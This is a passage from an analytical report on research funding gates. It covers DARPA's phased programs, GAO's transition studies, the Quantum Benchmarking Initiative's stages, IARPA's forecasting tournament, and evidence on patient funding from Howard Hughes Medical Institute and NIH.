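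These accounts fit together if the seaplane would have flown but cost too much to build. The program also revealed a problem that wind tunnel tests would have missed. Military Times' *DARPA ends cargo seaplane program, eyes new uses for tech* (2025) reported DARPA's view that someone still had to reconcile maritime construction with aircraft certification. Learning this by building a full-scale prototype would have cost much more.

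DARPA can also pause a program and change its terms instead of ending it. It did this with the X-65, an experimental aircraft that Aurora was also building. According to Janes, DARPA stopped development when the risks to cost and schedule grew too large, then restarted the project in August 2025 with Aurora as a co-investor. By December, Aurora expected a first flight in late 2027.

### What the phases saved

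| | Phase 1 | Later phases as planned | Where it stopped | Most that DARPA avoided paying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALASA | Six companies, at least $15.9 million | Boeing, up to $104.6 million | During Phase 2, at a test set in advance | $74 million |
| XS-1 | Three teams, $4 million for Boeing's first contract | Boeing, $146 million plus Boeing's own money | During Phase 2, when Boeing left | The unpaid part of $146 million |
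| Liberty Lifter | Two teams, then one | One full-scale seaplane | During Phase 1, by DARPA's decision | All the building and flight testing |

Liberty Lifter is the clearest case of phases saving money, because DARPA stopped it before committing to build anything large, though the agency put no figure on the saving. Stopping ALASA also saved money, but by then DARPA had probably spent well over half of what the completed program would have cost. The phases helped least with XS-1. They let DARPA fund three teams at low cost for three years, but once it signed a single agreement for all the remaining work, it could no longer learn anything from a rival design.

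The full planned cost also overstates what phasing saved. A program without phases could still have stopped after two explosions, and most government contracts allow the government to end them. With phases, the government knows what stopping will cost, has to review the program on a set date, and has spent less by then.

### How often programs reach a user

Three well-publicized stops are weak evidence of how DARPA usually behaves. In a 2015 review, GAO-16-5, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, tried to measure one part of that behavior, the share of DARPA programs that achieve transition. GAO looked at 150 programs that DARPA had successfully completed in fiscal years 2010 to 2014 and concluded that it couldn't report a reliable rate, because DARPA defined and assessed transitions inconsistently and tracked them poorly.

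DARPA and GAO disagreed about the outcome of one program in the sample. DARPA had counted it as a transition because of "follow-on development". GAO counted it as a failure to transition because its funding had ended, according to Nextgov's *Watchdog* (2015).

GAO then studied a random sample of ten programs to see what helped. The most important factors were demand from the military or industry and a link to a field in which DARPA had a lasting interest. Both were generally visible when a program began. This suggests that asking at the start who would want the result may be more useful than running another technical test at the end of Phase 1. The sample was small, though, and because it included only completed programs, it cannot show why others stopped.

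GAO also found that DARPA's periodic program reviews did not regularly assess plans for transition. It recommended adding these assessments to the existing milestone reviews, training managers more, and releasing technical data more widely. The Defense Department disagreed, saying that the director already discussed transition throughout a program's life. GAO closed all three recommendations as not implemented.

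An older study, Richardson's *Transitioning DARPA Technology* (2001), reached a much more flattering figure. DARPA paid the Potomac Institute for Policy Studies, a think tank, to examine its record, and Richardson counted 124 unclassified products that had reached the military over 40 years, or about three a year (the text gives 1.6, apparently a division error). Because a list of successes can't show a success rate, Richardson also followed 18 programs, which were all the new ones that could be identified from fiscal 1991 except one on drug enforcement, left out as untypical.

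Twelve of the 18 programs, or 67%, had transitioned. Richardson had expected about 25%. The rate was higher than he expected partly because of the mix of programs. Nine either existed to put available technology into military equipment or were consortia in which industry shared the cost, and seven of those succeeded. Five of the other nine succeeded, or 56%. The rate was also higher because someone went looking for successes. Richardson's own earlier list of transitions from the 1990s had missed half of the 1991 successes.

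I would not rely heavily on the 67%. Even if the 18 programs were a random sample of DARPA's work, the true rate could be anywhere from about 41% to 87% from chance alone. The programs also all began in one year, and Richardson gave credit for adoption into a major development program as well as for equipment in use.

Three of the six programs that had not transitioned had no clear objective, no transition plan and little interest from the armed services. One, on diamond for cooling electronics, cut the price of the material from $1,000 a carat to less than $1. It would have passed a gate that checked only technical progress, but the services declined the material because they would have had to redesign existing systems to use it.

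### How often and how quickly DARPA stops

Neither study gives a rate of early termination, and no official figure seems to exist. The closest is Winchell's remark, reported by Aerospace America, that "some 70% of programs don't meet their metrics." He did not say how many of those programs DARPA had ended early or what period the figure covered.

A program can miss its targets without being stopped. If Winchell's 70% and Richardson's 67% applied to the same programs, at least 37 in every 100 would have missed their metrics and transitioned anyway. The two figures come from different decades, so the overlap is only an illustration, but it shows why a funder cannot infer one from the other. Ranka's estimate of five or ten in a hundred, which counts only programs that do both, is lower than either.

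Winchell's figure is a rough count of the bad results. The share of them that DARPA kept funding is still missing. In the worked example, that share had to stay below about 36%.

DARPA's reputation for stopping quickly rests mostly on what its own people say. Winchell encourages staff to end their own programs when an idea can go no further, and Ranka described managers and directors as ready to do so. The cases give mixed support. DARPA quickly abandoned ALASA's launches, about seven months after the first explosion and with another test in between. Liberty Lifter ended about 28 months after DARPA chose the teams. XS-1 missed its dates and ran for five and a half years until Boeing, not DARPA, ended it. In Richardson's sample, DARPA and industry spent about six years on a fuel cell for underwater drones before giving up.

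Some programs were stopped for reasons that had little to do with results. According to the Congressional Research Service, DARPA director Eberhardt Rechtin ended a "mechanical elephant", meant for transport in the jungles of Vietnam, before Congress could look into it. DARPA and the Navy began the Arsenal Ship, a cheap vessel packed with missiles, but the program ended when a new Chief of Naval Operations took office. These decisions were about politics and customers, so a phase plan would not have scheduled them.

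The savings from stopping programs leave out the effect on DARPA's partners. Former and current program managers told Richardson that companies hesitated to invest their own money without a long-term government commitment, and that the services were wary of DARPA because it might not see a program through. The services had reason to be wary. DARPA ended SPEAKeasy, a military radio program, two and a half years early with no sponsor ready to take it over, and its manager found one only by chance.

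An outsider can count stopped programs from DARPA's budget books only with care, because budgets also fall when programs are due to finish. DARPA's *Space Programs and Technology* (2015), published that February, attributed part of a planned fall in spending to the "drawdown" of ALASA, whose launches were due to end soon. The propellant did not explode until April, so anyone who counted falling budgets as cancellations would have identified ALASA correctly only by coincidence. An accurate count needs each program's planned end date, its actual end date and the reason for any difference. ARPA-E's project records come much closer to providing this than anything DARPA has published.

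## Competing teams cut by independent tests: quantum computing and forecasting

Keeping several teams in a program guards against a withdrawal like Boeing's from the spaceplane and lets the funder compare teams. Deciding which ones to keep is hard when each is trying something different. In its current work on quantum computing, DARPA relies on a large team of experts who examine each company's plans and hardware. In a forecasting tournament from 2011 to 2015, IARPA relied on a single number, calculated the same way for every team.

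### US2QC: a pilot for neglected designs

A quantum computer stores information in qubits, which can be single atoms, particles of light or tiny superconducting circuits. A large one should be able to solve some problems that ordinary computers can't, such as simulating complicated molecules or breaking common kinds of encryption. Qubits make frequent errors, though, so most designs for a useful machine are fault-tolerant, meaning the machine corrects errors as it runs.

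Experts disagreed about whether a useful quantum computer was decades away or much closer, and DARPA did not want to be surprised by an approach that few people were watching. In 2022 it asked to hear from anyone with a new way to build one in less than ten years, under a program called Underexplored Systems for Utility-Scale Quantum Computing (US2QC). A utility-scale computer is one whose computing is worth more than it costs. Quantum Computing Report (2023) suggested that the program was not meant for developers of superconducting and ion-trap machines, the more conventional designs.

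DARPA (2023) chose three companies for work it expected to take five years, in four phases. Atom Computing traps large arrays of atoms with light. PsiQuantum uses particles of light on silicon chips. Microsoft was working on topological qubits, which depend on an unusual, engineered state of matter. In the first phase, each company described its design to a team of experts from government laboratories and federally funded research centers.

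In December 2023 DARPA moved Microsoft and PsiQuantum into the second phase, to design a smaller fault-tolerant prototype. Its announcement, *Utility-Scale Quantum Program Advances Toward Prototyping* (2023), did not mention Atom Computing. In February 2025, after more than 50 experts had examined both remaining companies, DARPA (2025) selected them for the final phase. Micah Stoutimore, then the deputy program manager, later said in *The Quantum Benchmarking Initiative (QBI)* (2025) that conventional wisdom had given neither a serious chance of success.

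### What Stages A, B and C ask for

By then DARPA had expanded the pilot into the Quantum Benchmarking Initiative (QBI), which it announced in July 2024 and opened to conventional designs as well. DARPA uses QBI's three stages to assess whether any company can build a utility-scale quantum computer by 2033.

| | What the company has to show | Length | Most per company | Companies as of October 8, 2026 |
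|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stage A | A plausible design for the whole computer | 6 months | $1 million | 18 named entrants, 2 still in the stage |
| Stage B | A research plan that could produce it, with the risks and the prototypes needed to reduce them | About 12 months | $15 million | 11 entrants, 7 still in the stage |
| Stage C | Evidence from hardware that the computer can be built and will work as designed | About 36 months, varying by company | $300 million | 6 entrants, including 2 from US2QC |

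Stage A resembles a seedling in price, length and purpose. In its call for new entrants, *Quantum Benchmarking Initiative Topic (QBIT)* (2026), DARPA asks for a draft report within three months and reviews it in person in month 4. The government's experts then present their understanding of the design to the company, which delivers a final report in month 6. DARPA pays up to $150,000 after the opening meeting, $500,000 after the review and $350,000 for the final report.

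In Stage B, DARPA pays a company up to $5 million for tasks every company must do and up to $10 million more to prepare for Stage C. The second amount can't exceed a third of what the company spends in a year on developing its computer. In Stage C, DARPA's payments in any year can't exceed half of the company's development costs for that year.

A company in the final stage therefore has to find at least as much money elsewhere as it gets from DARPA, which keeps out companies that no investor or parent company will support. A company could still withdraw, as Boeing did, but the program would survive losing one of the six in Stage C.

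QBI moves companies between stages differently from CyPhER Forge, where bidders price the second phase before they start the first. In QBI, DARPA can invite a company to negotiate the next stage, but does not have to. It intends to begin those negotiations before the current stage ends, to avoid interrupting the work. The drawback is that DARPA may start bargaining before it has seen all the results of the current stage.

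### Who does the checking

By July 2025 the evaluation team had the equivalent of 137.5 full-time staff, drawn from more than 293 experts at DARPA and 11 other organizations, according to Stoutimore. In Stage A, physicists analyzed particular questions in depth, systems engineers assessed the whole design, and a third group estimated how useful the computer would be.

The engineers worked from a checklist of 50 items, grouped into 16 branches under three headings that covered the computer's parts, how it works, and how the company plans and manages its development. One item was a description of the whole system with a diagram of its components. Stoutimore showed a sample scorecard in which each entry had one of five grades, from "does not meet" to "greatly exceeds". He did not give a pass mark.

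DARPA tries to keep the evaluators independent of the companies. In answers to bidders' questions, DARPA's *Quantum Benchmarking Initiative Topic (QBIT)* (2026) warns that an organization paid to evaluate may be barred from Stage A because of the conflict of interest. Evaluators must also sign agreements on conflicts of interest and protecting the companies' data.

A team this large can cost more than the early stages it judges. At an assumed $300,000 a year per full-time position, the team would cost about $41 million a year. The 18 named Stage A companies could have received at most $18 million in total.

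In Stage C, the government team starts testing equipment. IBM (2026) expects independent experts to test and measure its hardware extensively. Edwards (2026) reports in *DARPA Adds 4 Companies to QBI's Final Stage* that IonQ's agreement runs through 2029, and that DARPA's team will test several generations of IonQ's machines against the company's own technical road map. The tests let DARPA find out whether Stage B promises were realistic, years before anyone finishes a utility-scale machine.

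### Who got through, and who did not

DARPA chose 18 companies for Stage A in April 2025 and named 16 of them, saying it was still negotiating with the other two (DARPA, 2025). Google joined in September 2025 and the French company Quandela in May 2026. In March 2026 DARPA said it had evaluated 20 companies (*Quantum Benchmarking Initiative expands quest to separate hype from reality*, 2026). By then it had named 19, including the two from the pilot, so it probably never named one of the 20.

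Eleven of the original 16 companies entered Stage B in November 2025 (DARPA, *Stage B Selection*, 2025). In October 2026 four of them, Atom Computing, Diraq, IBM and IonQ, moved on to Stage C. They joined Microsoft and PsiQuantum, which DARPA had admitted through the pilot. The other seven were still in Stage B, so no company had publicly failed that stage.

The five companies that did not go from Stage A to Stage B were Alice & Bob, Atlantic Quantum, Hewlett Packard Enterprise, Oxford Ionics and Rigetti. Quantum Computing Report pointed out that two of them were no longer separate entrants, because Google had absorbed Atlantic Quantum and IonQ had absorbed Oxford Ionics. Without those two, 11 of 14 companies passed, or 79%.

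DARPA has given no public reasons for the other three. It said in November 2025 that more teams would probably enter Stage B, but it had announced none by October 2026. DARPA removes a company from its list of participants when the company finishes a stage, and relists it only after it signs a contract for the next, so a missing company could have failed, left or still be negotiating. Google was listed in Stage A about 13 months after joining it, though the stage normally takes six.

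The silence protects companies' trade secrets and perhaps their share prices. A company that misses out may have a harder time with its next investor, or see its shares fall if it is publicly traded, according to *We all want Quantum Benchmarks*, a commentary on the industry by quantumfrontier. But the silence also keeps outsiders from knowing which technical weaknesses matter most or whether DARPA applied the same standard to everyone. DARPA could check this privately, because its scorecards show how often a team with weak results went forward anyway. That information is missing for seedlings.

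Atom Computing provides the best public evidence about how reliable the gate is. The company was absent from the pilot's second phase in 2023, joined QBI's Stage A in 2025 and reached the final stage less than three years after the pilot continued without it. Its technology may have improved, DARPA may have misjudged it the first time, or the company may have chosen to leave the pilot. It could come back because QBI reopened the competition. Under the current rules, rejected applicants may try again, though DARPA asks companies that got no further than Stage A to contact it first.

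DARPA also changed program managers without losing the program. Joe Altepeter, the founding manager, had run the work since the pilot. As his term was ending in March 2026, Stoutimore, his deputy since the start of QBI, took over. If a program is big enough to employ a deputy, one who already knows the evidence can keep a project from losing its sponsor.

### ACE: a tournament with one score

Results were easier to measure in forecasting. In 2011 IARPA began a four-year program, Aggregative Contingent Estimation (ACE), to find out how to produce more accurate forecasts of world events for the intelligence agencies. Five research teams recruited forecasters and chose their own methods for combining the forecasts. Each morning the teams had to submit probabilities for the same set of questions, such as whether any country would leave the euro zone by a given date. IARPA asked nearly 500 questions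 over the four years.

The best-known account is *Superforecasting* (2015), by the psychologist Philip Tetlock and the journalist Dan Gardner. Tetlock and Barbara Mellers led the winning team, the Good Judgment Project, so the book is not a neutral source. The scores are less open to doubt, since every team answered the same questions, which IARPA posed.

IARPA also used the simple average of a control group's forecasts as a baseline. This was hard to beat because errors in different directions partly cancel out, so the average of many people's forecasts is usually better than a typical individual's.

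IARPA measured accuracy with the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors in a forecaster's probabilities for each possible answer. The error is the difference between the probability and 1 if that answer turned out to be right, or 0 if it was wrong. A perfect forecast scores 0 and the worst possible scores 2. A forecaster who gives a 70% chance to "yes" and 30% to "no" scores 0.3² + 0.3² = 0.18 if the answer is yes, and 0.7² + 0.7² = 0.98 if it is no.

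| Probability given to "yes" | Score if the answer is yes | Score if the answer is no |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 70% | 0.18 | 0.98 |
| 90% | 0.02 | 1.62 |
| 100% | 0 | 2 |

Squaring the errors penalizes overconfidence. Suppose a forecaster believes the chance of "yes" is 70%. Reporting 70% gives an expected score of 0.7 × 0.18 + 0.3 × 0.98 = 0.42. Exaggerating to 90% worsens the expected score to 0.50, the same as always answering 50%. In general, if the true belief is *p* and the report is *q*, the expected score is 2(*q* − *p*)² + 2*p*(1 − *p*). Only the first term depends on the report, and it is smallest when *q* equals *p*, so the forecaster does best, on average, by reporting honestly.

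IARPA wanted teams to beat a control group by 20% in the first year, rising to 50% in the fourth. According to Tetlock and Gardner, the Good Judgment Project beat the control group by 60% in the first year, already passing the fourth-year target, and by 78% in the second. If the control group had scored 0.40, for example, the team would have scored 0.16 and then about 0.09. It also beat the other university teams by between 30% and 70%, and after two years IARPA dropped those teams and continued with the Good Judgment Project alone.

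The rivals may have done reasonably well by the program's original standard. If the 30% to 70% margins were reductions in the Brier score and applied to the second year, the closest rival would have beaten the control group by about 69%, and the weakest by about 27%. The closest rival would then have lost its place despite passing the fourth-year target. IARPA had set the targets before anyone knew what was possible, and they turned out to be too low to separate the teams.

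The Good Judgment Project learned much from its own experiments, which randomly assigned volunteers to conditions such as working alone or in a team, with or without training. A tutorial of about an hour improved accuracy by roughly 10%. The project also grouped together the top 2% of its forecasters, whom it called superforecasters. Its algorithms gave more weight to people with good records, then moved the combined forecast closer to 0% or 100%. They made this adjustment because each person tends to have only some of the relevant information and so forecasts cautiously, which makes the average too cautious.

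### Judging a plan or scoring a result

The two agencies used different gates largely because IARPA could see results sooner. Most of IARPA's questions resolved within a year, so it had a long record for each team before it decided whom to keep. DARPA will not know until about 2033 which of its companies could build a useful quantum computer, and it has to make most of its funding decisions before then, so it uses experts' assessments of the companies' plans instead. Funders of alignment research could rely on scores as IARPA did only if their questions resolved about as quickly as IARPA's.

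DARPA judges each company in QBI against fixed criteria, whereas IARPA compared its forecasting teams with each other. DARPA sets no limit on the number of companies per technology and says that QBI is not a competition, since several companies could succeed, or none. This makes sense when the designs may fail for unrelated reasons, because a funder that kept only the most promising plan could be left with nothing if that plan had an unexpected flaw. IARPA needed only one good forecasting method, so it had less reason to keep paying for the others once it had found a much better one.

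#### What the gates cost

DARPA's approach is expensive because each company that succeeds adds to the cost. Six companies at the $300 million maximum would cost $1.8 billion, or $600 million a year over three years, which is about 14% of DARPA's fiscal 2026 budget. If the seven companies still in Stage B followed them, the total could reach $3.9 billion. Actual spending will probably be lower, since each company's own spending limits what DARPA pays it, and IonQ has said that anything beyond its initial funding depends on future appropriations. DARPA also says that it will evaluate all viable approaches "for which there is available funding", so a limited budget could force it to rank companies even though its criteria don't require it to.

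The first two stages can cost DARPA up to $16 million per company, about 5% of the Stage C maximum. If DARPA then rejects the company, it avoids the Stage C commitment. In the worked example, a seedling could cost up to one-fifth of the program's price before the plan lost money, so 5% is well below that limit.

IARPA funded five teams for two years and then one team for two more, a total of 12 team-years. Keeping all five for four years would have taken 20, so the cut reduced the total by 40%. The forecasters cost little because most were volunteers who received a small gift certificate for a year of forecasting. IARPA also had to write clear questions and determine the answers, but it needed nothing like QBI's staff of evaluators.

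#### How a team could game them

A company in QBI has more room to present itself favorably. It writes its own plan, chooses which past results to emphasize, and proposes how to calculate its computer's dollar value. The program's definition of success depends on that value. The government's group on usefulness makes its own estimate, and its engineers can ask hard questions, but they are judging predictions about machines that nobody has built. Physicists still dispute the result behind Microsoft's qubits, according to quantumfrontier. DARPA's experts may have seen better evidence than the public has, but outsiders can't check their conclusion.

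Hardware tests in Stage C will leave less room for this. Stoutimore describes the stage as a move "from plans to proof" (Stanciuc, 2026, *DARPA picks 4 more teams to prove a useful quantum computer*). But by then DARPA may be paying a company tens of millions of dollars a year, and ending that funding will be harder than it was after Stage A.

ACE was harder to game, but it was still possible. The Brier score rewards honesty from a team that wants the lowest average score, but a team that only wants to beat a rival can gain by exaggerating. Suppose both teams believe an event has a 70% chance and the rival reports 70%. A team that reports 71% will have the better score 70% of the time, although its expected score is slightly worse. This advantage largely disappears over the hundred or more questions that IARPA asked in an average year, because the small penalties add up. A team that is far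 behind might still gamble on extreme forecasts near the end, because it has little to lose.

A numerical score can also leave out things the funder cares about. The Brier score did not measure whether an analyst could understand why a forecast was 80%, or whether the questions were the ones policymakers most needed answered. An expert reviewer can consider these things, but the decision is then harder to check.

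#### What was lost with the rival teams

When IARPA dropped the other teams, it lost independent groups that might have overtaken the leader with another approach. The Good Judgment Project made up for some of this by continuing to test methods against each other, including prediction markets, where people bet on events and the price serves as the forecast. But one team's leaders now chose which ideas to test.

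IARPA kept some of the rivals' work. Researchers at George Mason University had built a market in which people could also bet on how one event would affect the chance of another. After they left ACE, IARPA paid them through a separate program to run a similar market, SciCast, for questions about science and technology. A method that loses on one kind of question may be worth keeping for another, and IARPA could keep this one because it had a second program to fund it.

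The quantum companies that DARPA passed over have other sources of money. Quantumfrontier reports that six months after Rigetti missed Stage B, the US Commerce Department signed a letter of intent to buy up to $100 million of its shares. The department was probably more interested in having chip factories on American soil than in Rigetti's plan for a utility-scale computer, so the investment doesn't show that DARPA was wrong. But it means Rigetti can keep working on its design and could apply to DARPA again with better results.

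## Short review cycles in DARPA computing research, 2001 to 2009

University computer scientists who lost DARPA money in the early 2000s had few alternatives besides the NSF, whereas a quantum computing company that misses a stage of QBI can turn to investors. In 2005 the scientists' complaints reached Congress. They said that DARPA now decided every 12 to 18 months whether to continue a project, and that fundamental research rarely shows results so soon. Critics of gates still cite the case, but it is hard to interpret because the reviews coincided with tighter secrecy rules, a war and a shift of money from universities to companies.

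Anthony Tether was DARPA's director at the time. In interviews that DARPA recorded, he said he arrived in June 2001, three months before the September 11 attacks. He left in February 2009.

### Long agreements and short ones

The fullest record of the dispute is *The Future of Computer Science Research in the U.S.* (2005), the transcript of a House Committee on Science hearing held that May. One witness was William Wulf, president of the National Academy of Engineering, who had done DARPA-funded research in the 1970s and early 1980s. Wulf said that in those years DARPA made very long agreements and monitored the work, but accepted that results might take five or ten years. By 2005, he said, it was signing short contracts and wanted something demonstrable every 12 months, which he thought made the work short-term however much money came with it.

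The older style produced impressive results. John McCarthy founded an artificial intelligence laboratory at Stanford in 1964, and DARPA supported it through the Vietnam War. Wulf listed computer networks, time-sharing (which lets many people use one computer at once) and parallel computing among the "crazy ideas" that a more cautious agency might have passed over.

These are the memories of people who received the money and who recall the successes better than the failures. DARPA was strict in some ways in the 1970s too. Heilmeier's eight questions, with their mid-term and final exams, date from the middle of that decade. Wulf also thought the drift toward safer work had begun many years before the Iraq war accelerated it.

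### The critics' case

David Patterson of the University of California, Berkeley, and Edward Lazowska of the University of Washington made the best-known complaint in an editorial in *Science*, which the committee reprinted. They objected to more classified research, limits on the participation of noncitizens, and go/no-go reviews every 12 to 18 months. They argued that these policies discouraged university researchers and showed that DARPA was shifting from frontier research to making existing ideas usable.

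Lazowska and Patterson's main example was TCP, a core internet protocol that DARPA had funded in the 1970s. In *Computing Research*, a longer article, they explained that a prize for TCP's inventors had given them a "news hook" for the editorial. Both had chaired the Computing Research Association, which represented researchers who stood to gain from more funding. In the association's newsletter, Harsha (2005, *Computing Research Gains Congressional Focus*) credits a series of news reports and studies with bringing the complaint to Congress.

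The critics had some support outside academia. The Defense Science Board, an independent committee that advises the Pentagon, reviewed the supply of advanced microchips in February 2005. The Computing Research Association's *Defense Science Board on the Impact of Changes to DARPA IT R&D* (2005) praised the review's appendix on how DARPA's new policies would affect the military's long-term mission.

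Wulf argued that the damage would be hard to see. Ideas take about 15 years to get from laboratory to product, so industry would go on using old research for years after DARPA stopped paying for new work. Nobody would know which discoveries had been lost. This is plausible, but it also means the critics could not point to much evidence in 2005.

### Tether's defense of the gates

DARPA asked researchers to name the first thing that had to be true for an idea to work, then the second, and did not pay for work on the second until they had shown the first. Tether told the House Committee on Science that "deliverables" was the wrong word for these steps. He compared the practice to a university's refusal to award a degree after four years without an exam. ALASA's late propellant tests show why this approach makes sense.

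The method works best when a team knows the steps in advance and can clearly tell whether each one worked, as in propellant testing. It works less well in a new field of mathematics, where a researcher may not know the second step until they see how the first one failed.

According to Tether, the gates also did not cover all of DARPA's research funding. The Pentagon divides research money into basic research, applied research and technology development. DARPA gave out its basic research money, about $150 million a year, as grants that typically lasted two or three years and had few conditions. Universities received $90 million of this. They received about $450 million a year from DARPA in all, so roughly four-fifths of their DARPA money came from the other two categories, where Tether defended the use of go/no-go decisions.

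Tether had some evidence that DARPA was not abandoning long-range work. The agency's basic research budget tripled from $54.9 million in fiscal 1999 to $169.9 million in fiscal 2005. He also submitted a list of 77 research efforts, including quantum computing, computers that learn from their users, and the topological data analysis program that grew out of Carlsson's seedling. The list shows that DARPA still funded ambitious topics, but it doesn't establish whether the agency's reviews gave researchers enough time for them.

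Tether's defense was weaker on computer science. He showed the committee charts of DARPA's total spending at universities and its total spending on computer science, and neither total had fallen much. The committee's chairman, Sherwood Boehlert, pointed out that the complaint was about computer science at universities, which neither chart showed.

### Where the university money went

According to DARPA's own figures for that category, compiled for the Senate, computer science funding to universities fell 43%, from $214 million in fiscal 2001 to $123 million in fiscal 2004. DARPA's total spending on computer science rose from $546 million to $583 million over the same period, so the universities' share fell from 39% to 21%.

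DARPA gave a reason for each of the largest cuts. The second-to-last row of the table is the total minus those cuts.

| University computer science funding | 2001 ($ million) | 2004 ($ million) | Change ($ million) | DARPA's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-performance computing | 67 | 14 | −53 | Moved from research to building computers |
| Intelligent software | 28 | 8 | −20 | Moved from research to applications |
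| Information security | 20 | 4 | −16 | More of the work became secret |
| Asymmetric threats (predicting terrorism) | 11 | 0 | −11 | Congress cancelled the program |
| Everything else | 88 | 97 | +9 | |
| Total | 214 | 123 | −91 | |

The four cuts add up to $100 million, more than the net decline. Secrecy and Congress account for $27 million of that, and the other $73 million came from programs whose work had moved beyond research. DARPA did not attribute any of the cuts to failed reviews, but it did not report how many projects had failed one.

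Phases probably reduced university funding more than gates did. Universities do much of the early research in a phased program and companies do most of the building, so universities receive less money as a program advances, even if every team passes every gate. To keep university funding level, DARPA would have had to start new research programs as fast as the old ones matured. Tether told the committee in 2003 that DARPA was short of ideas rather than money, which surprised many computer scientists who had ideas but no funding.

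The 43% figure is probably somewhat too high. DARPA counted only its direct contracts with universities, and some universities stayed in the high-performance computing program as subcontractors. In fiscal 2003, subcontracts brought universities another $75 million across all fields. The hearing charter also cites data from leading computer science departments, whose share of funding from DARPA roughly halved between fiscal 1999 and 2004. That period began two years before Tether arrived, so he may not have caused all of the decline.

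Several researchers who stopped working with DARPA gave reasons other than reviews. Leonard Kleinrock, a pioneer of the internet's predecessor, turned down a project because DARPA required graduate assistants to be American citizens. Deborah Estrin of UCLA had no DARPA funding for the first time in 15 years, and complained that officials had asked her team to remove public links to its software.

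Estrin had worked on sensor networks, and DARPA and its critics disagreed about funding for that research. The *New York Times* reported cuts at as many as five campuses. DARPA replied that the program's university funding had risen from a planned $18.8 million to $26.1 million, although some universities had received less and defense contractors would do most of the next phase. Both accounts could be true, but they contain little information about review gates.

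Other funders did not make up the difference. The NSF had once funded 30% to 35% of computing proposals but only 16% in 2004, according to IEEE Spectrum's *U.S. Defense Dollars for Computer Science Plunge*. Its grants were typically $150,000 or less, too small for large multiyear projects. DARPA was only partly responsible for the competition for NSF grants. The top 24 computer science departments had also increased their faculty by 27% in four years, and scientists in other fields had begun applying for the same money.

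The evidence that the reviews themselves did harm therefore comes mainly from researchers' testimony. This is still useful because the researchers knew how the reviews affected their choice of problems, which a budget table cannot show.

### The 2007 budget cut

The reviews also caused DARPA trouble with the Pentagon's comptrollers. According to *Darpa Takes $300 Million Hit*, a January 2007 news report, the comptrollers cut DARPA's next annual budget by $300 million, about 10%, and planned to cut another $200 million the year after. The report relied on an internal budget document obtained by the newsletter Inside Defense. In the document, the comptrollers praised DARPA's regular project reviews for linking money to results, but wrote that the reviews had slowed spending. They also noted that DARPA had not hired program managers as fast as its budget had grown.

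Gates can easily cause this kind of problem. If DARPA holds back the $20 million for the second phase of the worked example's program until the gate, two-thirds of the budget is uncommitted until then. In the accounts, the program looks the same as one that has asked for more money than it can use.

The comptroller would be partly right. If half of such programs fail at the gate, DARPA will not need half of the money it has held back for them. But stopping them benefits DARPA only if it can spend that money on something better. If the Pentagon takes the money away, the agency loses it whenever a manager stops a program, but would have kept it had the manager committed it to both phases at the start. An agency that learned this would soon stop enforcing its gates. DARPA could protect itself by telling its budget office the date of each gate and having other projects ready to use the money.

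The reviews may not have been the only cause of the cut. The shortage of managers would have slowed spending anyway, and the same budget document included an extra $300 million for a new nuclear warhead. Comptrollers who needed money for something else may have looked for an agency that was slow to spend its own.

### Why exploration may need patience

The economist Gustavo Manso gave the critics' argument a formal basis in *Motivating Innovation* (2011). In his model, someone chooses between a familiar method and an untested one, and learns from the results. To encourage use of the untested method, an employer or funder should tolerate early failure, reward long-term success and give prompt feedback. It helps if the funder promises not to end the work after a poor start, even if ending it would then be the sensible choice.

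That promise conflicts with treating funding as an option, which is valuable because the funder can stop after bad news. In the worked example, the idea and its odds were fixed, but Manso argues that researchers choose their ideas knowing how the funder will judge them.

As an invented example, suppose a researcher can choose between two projects that would each give a clear result within a year. The safe one has a 90% chance of working and would be worth $20 million to the funder if it did. The bold one has a 30% chance and would be worth $100 million. On average, the safe project is worth $18 million and the bold one $30 million, so the funder would prefer the bold one. But a researcher whose laboratory closes after a failed review will probably choose the safe one. The funder would then lose an average of $12 million per project, although its reviews would appear to be working well because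 90% of projects passed.

DARPA has some protection against this because its program managers set the goals and can turn down timid proposals. But Tether said DARPA negotiated the tests with the people doing the work, so researchers could propose tests they knew they could pass.

### Howard Hughes investigators and NIH grantees

The best evidence on patient, long-term funding comes from biology. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2009; published in the *RAND Journal of Economics* in 2011) compares two ways of funding biomedical research in the United States. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder, typically gives a grant to a specific project for three to five years, and the money stops if the NIH does not renew it. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a private nonprofit, chooses people rather than projects. It usually appoints them for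 five years, is lenient at the first review, and pays for two more years if it decides to drop someone.

The economists followed 73 scientists whom the Howard Hughes Medical Institute appointed between 1993 and 1995. The comparison group was 393 scientists who had won prestigious early-career prizes and relied mainly on NIH grants. Because the institute does not choose at random, the economists gave more weight to prizewinners whose records resembled those of the Howard Hughes scientists. They then compared how much each group's output changed after the appointments. They left out 49 scientists who had no good match in the other group.

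| Papers published | Estimated effect of a Howard Hughes appointment | Approximate 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| All papers | +39% | +13% to +73% |
| Among the 5% most cited | +55% | +13% to +113% |
| Among the 1% most cited | +97% | +23% to +215% |

The Howard Hughes scientists also published 35% more papers that did worse than the least successful paper of their earlier careers, and the subjects of their papers changed more. Azoulay and colleagues take this as a sign that the scientists were taking bigger risks, since an institute that had only picked the best people would not expect more failures.

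The two groups performed about equally well for three years after the appointments, and the Howard Hughes scientists did better only after four or five. A reviewer who compared them at a 12- or 18-month gate, or even at three years, would have seen no benefit from the more patient funding.

#### How much the comparison proves

Because the comparison was not an experiment, the Howard Hughes panels may simply have been good at spotting scientists who were about to do bolder work anyway, and adjusting for past papers would not correct for that. Howard Hughes scientists also had more money, and per dollar they did not publish more papers than the NIH group. The reviewer at Nintil thought the effect might be too large to be true, and doubted that a program for a small elite would work as well for everyone. Azoulay and colleagues share that doubt, partly because the institute's detailed feedback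 takes up a lot of leading scientists' time.

The study also cannot show which feature mattered, because Howard Hughes scientists had longer funding, more freedom, better feedback and a more gradual phase-out all at once. The review interval may have contributed a lot or very little. NIH grants are also a poor stand-in for DARPA contracts. Tether's review cycles were shorter than NIH grants, so their effect might have been worse, but NIH grants lack a program manager who can help a team change direction after a disappointing result.

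The Howard Hughes Medical Institute also ended the funding of 15.5% of the scientists at the first review and 28.3% of the rest at the second, or about 39% in total. Publishing more highly cited papers made renewal more likely at the second review but not at the first. The first review comes late and mainly assesses whether the scientist has tried something new.

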